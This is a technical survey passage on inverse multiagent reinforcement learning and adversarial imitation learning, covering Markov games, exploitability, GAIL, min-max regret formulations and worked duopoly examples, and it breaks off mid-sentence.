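# Inverse multiagent reinforcement learning and apprenticeship learning with generative adversarial methods

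## Games, equilibria and learning from demonstrations

Inverse multiagent reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the rewards of several interacting agents from a record of their behaviour. The agents might be drivers at a junction or firms bidding in an electricity market, where each one's result depends on what the others do. A solution is a set of rewards under which no agent could have done better by changing only its own behaviour. Multiagent apprenticeship learning also requires finding policies, or rules for acting, that reproduce the recorded behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, starts with known rewards and finds, by trial and error, behaviour that earns them.

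Many methods for both problems set two optimisers against each other. One proposes rewards or policies, and the other searches for a fault in the proposal, either a deviation that would have given some agent a higher reward or a difference between the proposed and recorded behaviour. "Generative adversarial" comes from generative adversarial networks, a 2014 technique in which one neural network produces artificial data, such as images, while a second learns to distinguish it from real data.

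### Markov games and their equilibria

The Markov game is the usual model of agents interacting over time. It has a set of states and a set of actions for each of its $n$ players. At every step, the players see the state $s$ and choose their actions simultaneously. The state and the joint action $a$ determine each player's reward $r_i(s,a)$ and the probabilities of the next state. With one player, the model reduces to the Markov decision process of ordinary reinforcement learning.

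A policy $\pi_i$ gives the probability of each of player $i$'s actions in each state. A policy profile $\pi$ consists of one policy per player, and $\pi_{-i}$ denotes the other players' policies. Playing a profile produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and joint actions. Player $i$'s discounted return on a trajectory is $\sum_t \gamma^t r_i(s_t,a_t)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. $V_i(\pi)$ is the average return over the trajectories that $\pi$ produces. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the game continues after each step, so a game with $\gamma = 0.9$ lasts ten steps on average.

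A Nash equilibrium is a policy profile from which no player gains by changing its own policy alone. A player's regret is what it would gain by a given deviation while the others keep their policies. Exploitability takes the best deviation for each player and adds up the gains:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \sum_{i} \max_{\pi_i'} \left[ V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi) \right].$$

It is never negative, because a player's options include keeping its current policy, and it is zero exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

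In a one-step example, two drivers reach a narrow crossing, and each either goes or waits. The first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff.

| | Second driver goes | Second driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| First driver goes | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| First driver waits | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

If both wait, either driver could get 3 instead of 0 by going, so each has a regret of 3 and the exploitability is 6. If both go, each would gain 11 by waiting, so the exploitability is 22. If the first goes and the second waits, the first would lose 3 by switching and the second would lose 11, so the exploitability is zero and the profile is a Nash equilibrium.

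Some papers use the largest single gain instead of the sum. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) call this the Nash gap in *Matching Multiple Experts*. It is 3 when both drivers wait. The two measures are zero at the same profiles, but a bound on the Nash gap can be up to $n$ times looser when restated as a bound on exploitability.

The crossing has two more Nash equilibria. In one, the second driver goes and the first waits. In the other, each driver goes with probability 3/14, which gives the opposite driver equal expected payoffs from going and waiting.

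Two other equilibrium concepts recur in this literature. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a recommended action from a shared signal, and no player gains by deviating from its recommendation while the others follow theirs. For example, a traffic light could let each driver go first half the time, giving each an average payoff of 2. In a quantal response equilibrium, players can make mistakes, but they choose better actions more often than worse ones. The probability of choosing an action is typically proportional to the exponential of its expected payoff, given that the other players choose in the same noisy way.

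### Learning from a single expert

Work on inferring rewards began with one agent. Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to learn from an expert's demonstrations, ignores rewards. It fits a policy by supervised learning, treating each recorded state as an input and the expert's action as the correct output. Small errors carry the learner into states the expert never visited, where it makes larger errors.

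Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward behind the actions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives their condition from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as its reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. For a reward $R$ that depends only on the state, the expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

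$$(P_E - P_a)(I - \gamma P_E)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{in every state.}$$

Here $P_E$ holds the transition probabilities under the expert's actions and $P_a$ those under action $a$. The inverse matrix converts rewards into long-run values, so the inequality requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those reached by any other action. The condition is linear in $R$, so finding a reward is a linear program. But $R = 0$ always satisfies the condition, and so do many other rewards. Ng and Russell chose among them with a heuristic, preferring the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives.

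Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to imitate an expert without identifying the expert's true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum $w \cdot \phi(s)$ of $k$ known features of the state. In driving, a feature might record whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. A policy's expected return is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where the feature expectations $\mu(\pi)$ are the expected discounted totals of each feature under the policy. If the learner's feature expectations lie within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, its return lies within $\epsilon$ of the expert's for every admissible $w$.

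Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then runs reinforcement learning on those weights to get a new policy, and repeats until the margin falls to $\epsilon$. The output is a mixture of the policies found along the way. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop stops after a number of rounds of order $\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}$, and that

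$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations suffice for success with probability $1-\delta$. With ten features, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 1$ (a tenth of the largest possible return), the formula asks for about 12,000 demonstrations. That is a worst-case guarantee, and it says little about how many a typical problem needs.

Feature matching still leaves a choice open, because many policies can share the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved it by choosing, among all distributions over paths that match the expert's feature counts, the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that commits least to anything the data do not require. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

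$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $f_\zeta$ counts the features along path $\zeta$, $\theta$ holds the reward weights, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Equally rewarding paths are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The method picks the $\theta$ that gives the recorded paths the highest likelihood. The gradient of the log-likelihood is simply the expert's feature counts minus the model's, so learning stops when the two agree.

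Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On held-out trips, its most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance the driver actually drove, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route and 75.3% for an earlier margin-based method. The gain is modest, but the model also assigns a probability to every route, which margin-based methods cannot do.

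Later work applies the same idea to policies. The maximum-entropy objective then becomes

$$\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r] - \max_{\pi}\left( \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] + H(\pi) \right),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$ is the expected discounted return under $\pi$ and $H(\pi)$ is the causal entropy, a discounted measure of how random the policy's choices are. The inner problem finds the best policy for a candidate reward, with a bonus for randomness. The outer problem picks the reward under which the expert compares best with that policy. This is already a contest between two optimisers, and an expensive one, because every change of reward calls for another round of reinforcement learning.

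### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked which policy comes out at the end of that procedure, and whether one could compute it without the reward in between. Their answer rests on the occupancy measure,

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi),$$

which records how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Bergerault and colleagues multiply it by $1-\gamma$ so that it sums to one. The expected return is the sum of $\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all pairs, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every reward function.

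Ho and Ermon proved that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, followed by reinforcement learning on its output, yields a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. They work with costs, which are negative rewards. Raising the cost of a state-action pair that the learner visits more often than the expert does pushes the learner away from that pair. The costs are the Lagrange multipliers of the constraint $\rho_\pi = \rho_{\pi_E}$, which requires the two occupancy measures to be equal. If the costs can take any values without penalty, the match is exact.

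An exact match is a poor target in practice. A finite set of demonstrations leaves most state-action pairs in a large environment unseen, and a learner that matched the data exactly would have to avoid all of them. Restricting the costs to weighted sums of a few features, as Abbeel and Ng did, makes the problem manageable, but the learner may then match the expert on those features and on nothing else. Ho and Ermon chose a penalty on costs that avoids both difficulties, and it leads to the objective of generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL:

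$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{D}\; \sum_{s,a}\Big[\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\log D(s,a) + \rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\,\log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big)\Big] - \lambda H(\pi).$$

The sum runs over all state-action pairs, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus for randomness.

The generator is the policy $\pi$, which acts in the environment and so produces state-action pairs. The discriminator $D$ is a classifier that takes one such pair and outputs a number between 0 and 1, high if the pair looks like the learner's and low if it looks like the expert's. (Many later papers reverse this labelling.) Training alternates between the two:

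1. Run the current policy and collect trajectories.
2. Adjust $D$ by a gradient step, so that it separates those trajectories better from the expert's.
3. Adjust the policy by a reinforcement learning step that treats $\log D(s,a)$ as the cost.

The last step is a policy gradient update, which raises the probability of actions that led to high returns and lowers that of actions that led to low ones (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*). Ho and Ermon limit how far each update can move the policy, because gradient estimates from samples are noisy.

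For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator is $D = \rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi + \rho_{\pi_E})$. If the learner visits a state–action pair twice as often as the expert, $D$ is 2/3 and the learner's cost, $\log D$, is −0.41. If the expert visits the pair three times as often as the learner, $D$ is 1/4 and the cost is −1.39. Lowering its cost therefore moves the learner towards pairs it visits too rarely compared with the expert. Substituting the best $D$ into the objective gives, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. This divergence is zero only when the measures are equal, so minimising it makes the learner match the expert. At that point $D$ is 1/2 everywhere and the discriminator does no better than chance. This result assumes an ideal discriminator and unlimited data, and the alternating steps are not guaranteed to reach it.

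On nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never passed 60%. Cloning needed less data on one task, reaching with a simulated arm. GAIL saves demonstrations but not interaction with the environment, of which it needed about as much as training the expert from the true rewards. It also produces a policy but no reward function, so *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not count it as inverse reinforcement learning in the full sense.

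### What changes with several agents

When several agents learn at once, each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), who extended GAIL to Markov games in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that the environment is then no longer stationary for any one agent, because the others change their policies while it is adapting to them.

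A game may also have many equilibria. In a Markov decision process with known rewards, several policies may be optimal, but they all earn the same return, and an entropy bonus selects one of them. At the crossing, however, the correct payoffs allow three Nash equilibria with very different outcomes for the drivers, so the payoffs alone do not determine who goes first.

Imitating each agent separately can fail as well. In recordings from the crossing with the traffic light, each driver goes half the time and they never collide. If the recordings omit the light, two policies fitted separately will each go at random half the time. Both drivers will then go at once a quarter of the time, and the average payoff will fall from 2 to −1.5.

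Policies that exactly match the experts' joint behaviour may still not form an equilibrium. With one agent, matching the expert's occupancy measure secures the expert's return, whatever the policy does in states the expert never visits. With several agents, one that deviates can steer the game into unvisited states, where the demonstrations don't show how the others would respond. Bergerault and colleagues show that an exact match recovers the equilibrium if the experts' play reaches every state. Otherwise the Nash gap can grow in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the fastest rate possible with bounded rewards.

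The difficulty of the inverse problem depends on what information the observer has. In the easiest case, the observer knows the equilibrium and can compute the exact payoff of any deviation for given payoff parameters, as with the table for the crossing. Only the parameters are unknown, and a solution is an inverse Nash equilibrium, meaning parameters under which the observed profile is a Nash equilibrium.

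In a game with many steps, exact payoffs are rarely available. If the observer has the experts' policy profile and a simulator, they can still replace one player's policy at a time and estimate from samples how much that player would gain.

Researchers often have only recorded trajectories, or just summaries of them, such as market prices without the underlying bids. The method must then find rewards together with equilibrium policies that reproduce the recordings on average, a pair that Goktas and colleagues call a simulacrum. This is much harder than finding rewards that explain a known equilibrium, because the method must also find the equilibrium, and no known algorithm computes Nash equilibria efficiently in general.

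## Recovering payoffs when the equilibrium itself is observed

In the easiest version of the inverse problem, only some numbers in the players' payoff formulas are missing. For example, an analyst may know how much two firms produce and how the market price responds to their output, but not what production costs them. Knowing those costs would let the analyst predict what the firms would do under different rules. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos, 2025) considers a leader who learns a model of the players from their equilibrium choices, then adjusts the game so that selfish play comes closer to what is best for the group.

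The formula has to restrict the payoffs, because zero payoffs would explain any behaviour, just as a zero reward does for a single agent. Goktas and colleagues therefore assume that each player's payoff function $u_i(x;\theta)$ is known except for $\theta$, a vector of parameters from a known set $\Theta$. The strategy profile $x$ contains every player's strategy, which in a one-step game is a single choice, such as a quantity to produce or a probability for each action. Given an observed profile $x^\dagger$, the task is to find a $\theta$ that is an inverse Nash equilibrium. It need not be the true $\theta$, since several parameter values may explain the same behaviour.

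### Regret as the objective

The exploitability of $x^\dagger$ under a candidate $\theta$ measures how badly $\theta$ explains the observation. Minimising it gives

$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\;\max_{y}\; f(\theta,y), \qquad f(\theta,y)=\sum_i\Big[u_i(y_i,x^\dagger_{-i};\theta)-u_i(x^\dagger;\theta)\Big],$$

where $y$ contains one alternative strategy for each player. One optimiser chooses parameters to make the players' summed regret small, and the other chooses deviations to make it large. Goktas and colleagues call them the stabiliser and the destabiliser. Unlike in GAIL, nobody has to learn a policy.

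Their Theorem 3.1 states that, if $\Theta$ contains at least one inverse Nash equilibrium, the inverse Nash equilibria are exactly the values of $\theta$ that solve this problem. In the proof, each $y_i$ appears in only one term of the sum, so the inner maximum is the sum of each player's largest gain from deviating alone. These gains are never negative, and by assumption some $\theta$ makes them all zero, so the minimum of the whole problem is zero. At any $\theta$ that reaches this minimum, every gain must be zero, so no player can gain by deviating. Conversely, every inverse Nash equilibrium gives a value of zero and is therefore a solution.

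The argument holds for payoffs of any shape. It also provides a test of the model. If the minimum is above zero, no parameters in $\Theta$ explain the behaviour, so either the payoff formula is wrong or the players were not in equilibrium.

The formula evaluates each player's deviations with the other players' strategies fixed at those observed, so checking a candidate $\theta$ takes one separate optimisation per player. Computing an equilibrium from known payoffs is harder, because each player's best choice depends on what the others choose.

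### When the problem is convex

Theorem 3.1 says where the solutions are, but an algorithm still has to find them. Gradient methods are reliable if $f$ is convex in $\theta$ and concave in $y$, so that neither optimiser can get stuck at a point that is only locally best. Goktas and colleagues give two conditions that ensure this:

- Each player's strategy set is compact and convex, and its payoff is continuous and concave in its own strategy.
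- The parameter set $\Theta$ is compact and convex, and each player's regret for any given deviation is convex in $\theta$.

Games with finitely many actions meet both conditions if the players can randomise and the payoffs are linear in $\theta$. Expected payoffs are then linear in each player's own probabilities, and a linear function is both convex and concave.

Convexity in $\theta$ is enough to make the set of inverse equilibria convex. The maximum of several convex functions is convex, so exploitability is convex in $\theta$, and the set of parameters that minimize it is convex. The average of two inverse equilibria is therefore also an inverse equilibrium.

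The equilibria of a game often lack this property. At the crossing from the previous section, averaging the two equilibria in which one driver goes and the other waits gives a profile in which each driver goes half the time. This profile is not an equilibrium, because either driver could raise their expected payoff from −1.5 to 0.5 by always waiting.

Suppose an observer sees the first driver go and the second wait, and wants to know which payoff tables explain this. The first driver must get at least as much from going as from waiting when the second waits. The second must get at least as much from waiting as from going when the first goes. Both requirements are linear inequalities in the payoffs, so the average of any two tables that satisfy them also satisfies them. The inverse problem can therefore be tractable even when computing an equilibrium is not.

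### A duopoly, step by step

Two firms sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output. Both pay the same unknown cost $c$ per unit, and an observer sees each firm produce 3 units. The price is then 6 and each firm's profit is $3(6-c)$.

If one firm produced $y$ while the other kept producing 3, its profit would be $y(9-y-c)$. The best choice is $y=(9-c)/2$, which earns $(9-c)^2/4$. The largest gain from deviating is therefore

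$$\frac{(9-c)^2}{4}-3(6-c)=\frac{(c-3)^2}{4}.$$

With two firms, exploitability is $(c-3)^2/2$. It is zero only at $c=3$, so that is the only cost that explains the behaviour. (If the 12 were unknown as well, any price intercept and cost that differ by 9 would explain it.)

Algorithm 1 of Goktas and colleagues finds the answer by gradient descent ascent. At each step it makes two updates:

$$\theta\leftarrow\Pi_\Theta\big[\theta-\eta_\theta\nabla_\theta f(\theta,y)\big],\qquad y\leftarrow\Pi_{\mathcal X}\big[y+\eta_y\nabla_y f(\theta,y)\big].$$

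Both updates use the old values of $\theta$ and $y$. The $\eta$s are step sizes, $\mathcal X$ is the set of allowed strategy profiles, and $\Pi$ moves any point outside its allowed set to the nearest point in that set. The algorithm requires exact payoffs and gradients, so games where an observer can only sample payoffs need a stochastic version.

In the duopoly, the slope of $f$ with respect to $c$ is $6-y_1-y_2$, and its slope with respect to each firm's deviation is $9-c-2y_i$. Starting from $c=5$ and $y_1=y_2=3$ with a step size of 0.1, the first three steps are:

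| Step | $c$ | Each $y_i$ | Slope in $c$ | Slope in each $y_i$ | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.8 | 0.4 | −1.6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.96 | 2.64 | 0.72 | −1.24 | 1.921 |
| 3 | 4.888 | 2.516 | 0.968 | −0.92 | 1.782 |

The cost $c$ does not change on the first step, because the proposed deviation $y$ still equals the observed output of 3, and regret is then zero at any cost. But $y$ starts to fall, because each firm would do better to produce 2 if the cost were 5. Once $y$ is below 3, a lower cost makes cutting output less attractive, so $c$ begins to fall too.

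Further steps overshoot the answer. The estimate falls below 3 at step 22, reaches a minimum of about 2.88, and stays within 0.01 of 3 from step 50.

### How many steps it takes

The oscillation dies out here because a firm's profit curves downwards in its own output. When $f$ is linear in both arguments, the oscillation may persist. For example, with $f=\theta y$ and a fixed step size $\eta$, each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution at zero by $1+\eta^2$, so the estimates spiral outwards. For this reason, the guarantee in Theorem 3.2 applies to the average of all the parameter values the algorithm has visited, and the detailed version of the theorem uses shrinking step sizes.

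The theorem assumes the convexity conditions above and payoffs with smoothly varying gradients. Under these assumptions, enough steps bring the exploitability of $x^\dagger$ under the averaged parameters down to $\epsilon$. The paper is inconsistent about how many are enough. The theorem in the main text says a number of order $1/\epsilon$, while the prose beside it says $1/\epsilon^2$. The appendix settles the matter: its detailed statement requires

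$$T\ge\frac{\operatorname{diam}(\Theta\times\mathcal X)}{\epsilon^2},$$

where the diameter is the largest distance between two points in the combined search space. The proof takes this bound from *Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming*, by Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues (2009), whose analysis allows for noisy gradients. The proof therefore supports $1/\epsilon^2$ and not the faster rate.

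Two variants of gradient descent ascent need only on the order of $1/\epsilon$ steps. The extragradient method takes a trial step, measures the gradients there, and uses them to take the real step from the original point. This counteracts the spiralling but requires two gradient evaluations per step. The optimistic method achieves a similar effect with one new evaluation per step by using the change since the previous gradient to anticipate the next one. *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods* (2019) proves the faster rate for the averaged values of both. At $\epsilon=0.01$, the faster rate reduces the number of steps from 10,000 to 100, up to constants that depend on the game.

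The averaging still matters for extragradient. *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate* (Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues, 2020) proves that the error of the method's final value shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, and that no better general bound is possible. A user who keeps only the last estimate therefore again needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ steps in the worst case.

### Tests on synthetic markets

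Goktas and colleagues tested Algorithm 1 on economic games with known parameters, generating 500 instances of each type. Most were Fisher markets, in which buyers spend fixed budgets on a limited supply of goods. At a competitive equilibrium, each buyer purchases the best bundle they can afford and the prices match demand to supply. The equilibria of these markets are also the Nash equilibria of a game between a seller, who sets prices, and the buyers, who choose what to buy.

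Each market had three buyers and two goods, and the buyers' preferences were linear, Leontief or Cobb–Douglas. Linear buyers will substitute one good for the other at a constant rate. Leontief buyers want goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Cobb–Douglas buyers spend a fixed share of their budget on each good. In one set of runs the algorithm had to recover only the budgets, and in another it also had to recover the preference parameters, or "types".

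The other two games were duopolies with unknown production costs. In Cournot competition, firms choose quantities, as in the example above. In Bertrand competition, they choose prices, and the firm with the lower price takes the whole market.

| Game | Unknown | True parameters recovered | Average exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher, linear | Budgets | 100% | 0.0018 |
| Fisher, Leontief | Budgets | 36.8% | 0.2240 |
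| Fisher, Cobb–Douglas | Budgets | 100% | 0.0004 |
| Fisher, linear | Types and budgets | 12% | 0.0119 |
| Fisher, Leontief | Types and budgets | 1% | 0.1949 |
| Fisher, Cobb–Douglas | Types and budgets | 99.6% | 0.0004 |
| Cournot | Costs | 95.2% | 0.0000 |
| Bertrand | Costs | 78% | 0.0011 |

In the linear markets with unknown types and budgets, the algorithm recovered the true parameters in only 12% of markets. Under its parameters, however, the buyers and seller could gain almost nothing by deviating, so it nearly met the standard of Theorem 3.1. Some ambiguity is unavoidable in these markets, because doubling the value that a linear buyer places on every good changes none of its choices.

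The Leontief results fail by both standards. Leontief utility has kinks where its gradient is undefined, so the smoothness assumption of Theorem 3.2 does not hold. The theory also does not cover Bertrand competition, because a firm's profit jumps when it undercuts its rival, but there the algorithm still found costs that nearly explained the prices.

The payoffs in some of the missing Cournot cases may have been impossible to recover. The experimenters drew costs between 2 and 20 and the highest price any buyer would pay between 10 and 100. If these draws were independent, the cost was above that price about 3% of the time. In those cases neither firm produces anything, so the firms' behaviour shows only that the cost is too high.

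The recovery figures may also be somewhat too high. The algorithm stopped and the run counted as a success as soon as the estimate came within a relative error of 0.1 of the true parameters, so a run that passed near the true parameters on its way to a different solution would have counted.

### Earlier methods for correlated equilibria

Before this work, efficient methods for inverse games mostly dealt with correlated equilibria in games with finitely many actions. The reason is visible in the definition. Let $p(a)$ be the observed probability of joint action $a$. It is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player $i$, recommended action $j$ and alternative $k$,

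$$\sum_{a_{-i}}p(j,a_{-i})\big[u_i(j,a_{-i})-u_i(k,a_{-i})\big]\ge 0.$$

When $p$ is known and $u$ is not, these are linear inequalities in the payoffs, and a linear program can find a solution.

Recovering payoffs is difficult in large games because a payoff table needs an entry for every joint action, and 20 players with two actions each have about a million joint actions. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, showed how to avoid writing the table down when a few parameters determine the payoffs. In a graphical game, each player's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours in a network. If every player has two actions, a player with three neighbours needs only 16 payoff entries. For graphical games and several other common types, including congestion games, where players share resources such as roads, they gave linear programs whose size grows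 only polynomially with the number of players. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players randomise independently, so the same programs can find payoffs that explain it. Kuleshov and Schrijvers concluded that Nash equilibria are easy to rationalise even though they are hard to compute.

That conclusion depends on knowing the structure of the game. If the observer must also work out which players are neighbours, the problem is NP-hard, even with only three candidate networks for each observed game.

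Trivial answers are also awkward to exclude. Kuleshov and Schrijvers require each player's payoff parameters to add up to one, which rules out setting them all to zero, but in a graphical game, equal payoffs for every outcome still satisfy this constraint. To avoid this, they suggest choosing the non-negative payoffs with the highest entropy. Equal payoffs have the highest entropy, however, so some other criterion is needed.

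Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013), in *Computational Rationalization*, instead aimed to predict behaviour from a small sample of it. They assumed that a player's payoff is a weighted sum $w\cdot u_i(a)$ of known features, such as a driver's travel time and fuel use, with unknown weights $w$. Since any $w$ might be the true one, they required the predicted behaviour to have no more regret than the real behaviour under every possible $w$.

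That sounds like infinitely many conditions, but it reduces to a finite set of linear ones. Let $r_g(\sigma)$ be the average change in the features when a player makes deviation $g$ from behaviour $\sigma$. For each deviation $f$, the predicted behaviour $\hat\sigma$ must satisfy

$$r_f(\hat\sigma)=\sum_g \eta_f(g)\,r_g(\sigma),$$

for some non-negative weights $\eta_f(g)$ that add up to one. The regret for $f$ under the prediction is then an average of regrets under the real behaviour, whatever $w$ is, and an average cannot exceed the largest of its terms.

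Many distributions satisfy these conditions, and Waugh and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, as Ziebart and colleagues did for a single agent. It has the form

$$\hat\sigma(a)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_f r_f(a\mid\theta_f)\Big),$$

where $r_f(a\mid\theta_f)$ is the gain from deviation $f$ at joint action $a$, computed with weights $\theta_f$. Joint actions that players would regret are exponentially less likely. Each deviation has its own weights $\theta_f$, so the method produces a prediction without settling on a single payoff function.

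The advantage is that the data only have to pin down the average regrets, not the probability of every joint action. To estimate them all to within a fraction $\epsilon$ of the largest possible regret, with probability $1-\delta$, the method needs about

$$\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2\,|\Phi|\,d}{\delta}$$

observations, where $|\Phi|$ is the number of deviations and $d$ the number of features. One of their tests had seven drivers choosing among four routes. That makes 16,384 joint actions, but only 84 ways for one driver to swap one route for another, and four features. For $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives about 480 observations.

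In the test, the method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. Counting how often each joint action occurred became more accurate than the method only after 10,000. Counting eventually does better because the simulated drivers had settled on the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, and the regret conditions do not favour that equilibrium over others.

The method also predicted better than logistic regression on real data, the decisions of six hotel chains to open or close hotels in 40 Texas counties. Its predictions were 6.3% better than those of a baseline that ignored the counties' characteristics, compared with 2.6% for logistic regression and 4.3% for a single-agent inverse method. The three methods were equally good at predicting whether any chain would act, so all of the advantage came from predicting which one would. In a laboratory market-entry game, however,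 logistic regression, which does not model strategic behaviour, predicted better on small samples once both methods had detailed features of past play.

*Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) still uses this approach as the baseline for inferring drivers' payoffs in two-player games much like the crossing.

The min-max formulation of Goktas and colleagues generalises the optimisation problem behind the prediction formula of Waugh and colleagues. It covers Nash equilibria and continuous choices, and its solutions include every inverse equilibrium, not only those that maximise entropy. In the duopoly, a firm can deviate to any quantity, so a linear program would need infinitely many inequalities. The destabiliser instead searches for the most profitable deviation.

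### Observations that are not quite equilibria

All the guarantees for the min-max method assume that $x^\dagger$ is an exact equilibrium, but real observations contain measurement errors and players make mistakes. Suppose the observer of the duopoly records outputs of 3 and 3.6. The first firm's output is optimal if the cost is 2.4 and the second's if it is 1.8, so no common cost explains both. Exploitability still has a minimum of 0.045 at $c=2.1$, but Theorem 3.1 does not establish whether 2.1 is a good estimate of the cost.

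Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, define their loss as the average exploitability of the observed profiles in a dataset collected under different conditions, such as different levels of demand. The loss is convex when payoffs are linear in the parameters. Multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the loss by the same constant, so they fix the scale, for example by requiring non-negative parameters that add up to one.

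Analysts would usually like to minimise the prediction error, the squared distance between the observed profile and the nearest equilibrium of the estimated game. That requires computing equilibria repeatedly, which is rarely practical. A common substitute uses the fact that, at an equilibrium of a concave game, no player's payoff slopes upwards in any direction that player can move. The resulting "variational inequality" loss extends the slopes at the observed profile in straight lines to the edge of the allowed set. *Inverse Game Theory* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same idea to estimate payoffs in games with many players.

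The duopoly shows how the three measures differ. Suppose that outputs can range from 0 to 6, the firms produce 3 each, and the estimated cost is 5. Each firm's profit then appears to fall by 2 per extra unit of output. Extrapolating that slope to zero output gives an apparent gain of 6 per firm, so the variational inequality loss is 12. Because the profit curve bends, the real gain is only 1 per firm, and exploitability is 2. The predicted equilibrium is 7/3 per firm, so the prediction error is about 0.9.

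Feik and colleagues proved that the three always stand in this kind of relation:

$$\Big(\mu-\frac L2\Big)\,\ell_{\text{pred}}\;\le\;\ell_{\text{sub}}\;\le\;\ell_{\text{VI}}.$$

Here $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction error, $\ell_{\text{sub}}$ is the new loss and $\ell_{\text{VI}}$ is the variational inequality loss. The constant $L$ bounds the curvature of a player's payoff in its own choice, and $\mu$ measures how strongly the players' incentives, taken together, pull them back towards equilibrium. If $\mu > L/2$, a small loss guarantees a small prediction error.

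That condition is demanding. In the duopoly, $\mu=1$ and $L=2$, so the constant on the left is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing about prediction. A sharper version for quadratic payoffs also gives zero. If each firm also paid a cost of $\gamma/2$ times the square of its output, the constant would be $\gamma/2$ and the guarantee would hold.

To minimise the loss, Feik and colleagues compute each player's best response exactly at every step, instead of taking a gradient ascent step on a deviation as Algorithm 1 does. They then update the parameters using the difference between the observed choices and the best responses. With plain gradient steps of size 0.1, the duopoly estimate would go from 5 to 4.8, 4.62 and 4.458, compared with 4.888 after three steps of Algorithm 1. The worst-case number of steps is still of order $1/\epsilon^2$, and each step takes more computation unless best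 responses are easy to compute.

The experiments used 50 simulated Cournot games with 20 firms and seven markets. With almost no noise, both the new loss and the variational inequality loss gave near-perfect predictions. Once the noise passed about 5% of the size of the observed outputs, prediction error rose sharply with the variational inequality loss but slowly with the new one. At high noise, more training data made predictions worse with the variational inequality loss and better with the new one. This is probably because a method that fits only slopes can make inconsistent observations look acceptable by flattening the estimated payoffs until no choice seems to matter much. The new loss makes this harder because it measures the full gain from a best response.

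The advantage disappears when each player's payoff is linear in its own choice, because linear extrapolation from the slope then gives the exact gain, so the two losses are equal. This holds for every game with finitely many actions in which the players randomise, such as the crossing.

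## Recovering rewards in games that unfold over time

The duopoly in the previous section has a profit formula, so an observer can compute exactly what a firm would gain by changing its output. In a Markov game, the observer usually has to simulate play to estimate what a player would gain by changing its policy. The regret objective is the same, but finding profitable deviations is no longer a concave problem.

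### Regret over a whole game

A Markov game is also a one-step game in which each player's single choice is an entire policy, so the min-max characterisation still applies. Let $\pi^\dagger$ be the observed policy profile and $V_i(\pi;\theta)$ player $i$'s expected return when the rewards have parameters $\theta$. Corollary 1 of Goktas and colleagues states that, if some $\theta$ in $\Theta$ makes $\pi^\dagger$ a Nash equilibrium, the inverse Nash equilibria are exactly the solutions of

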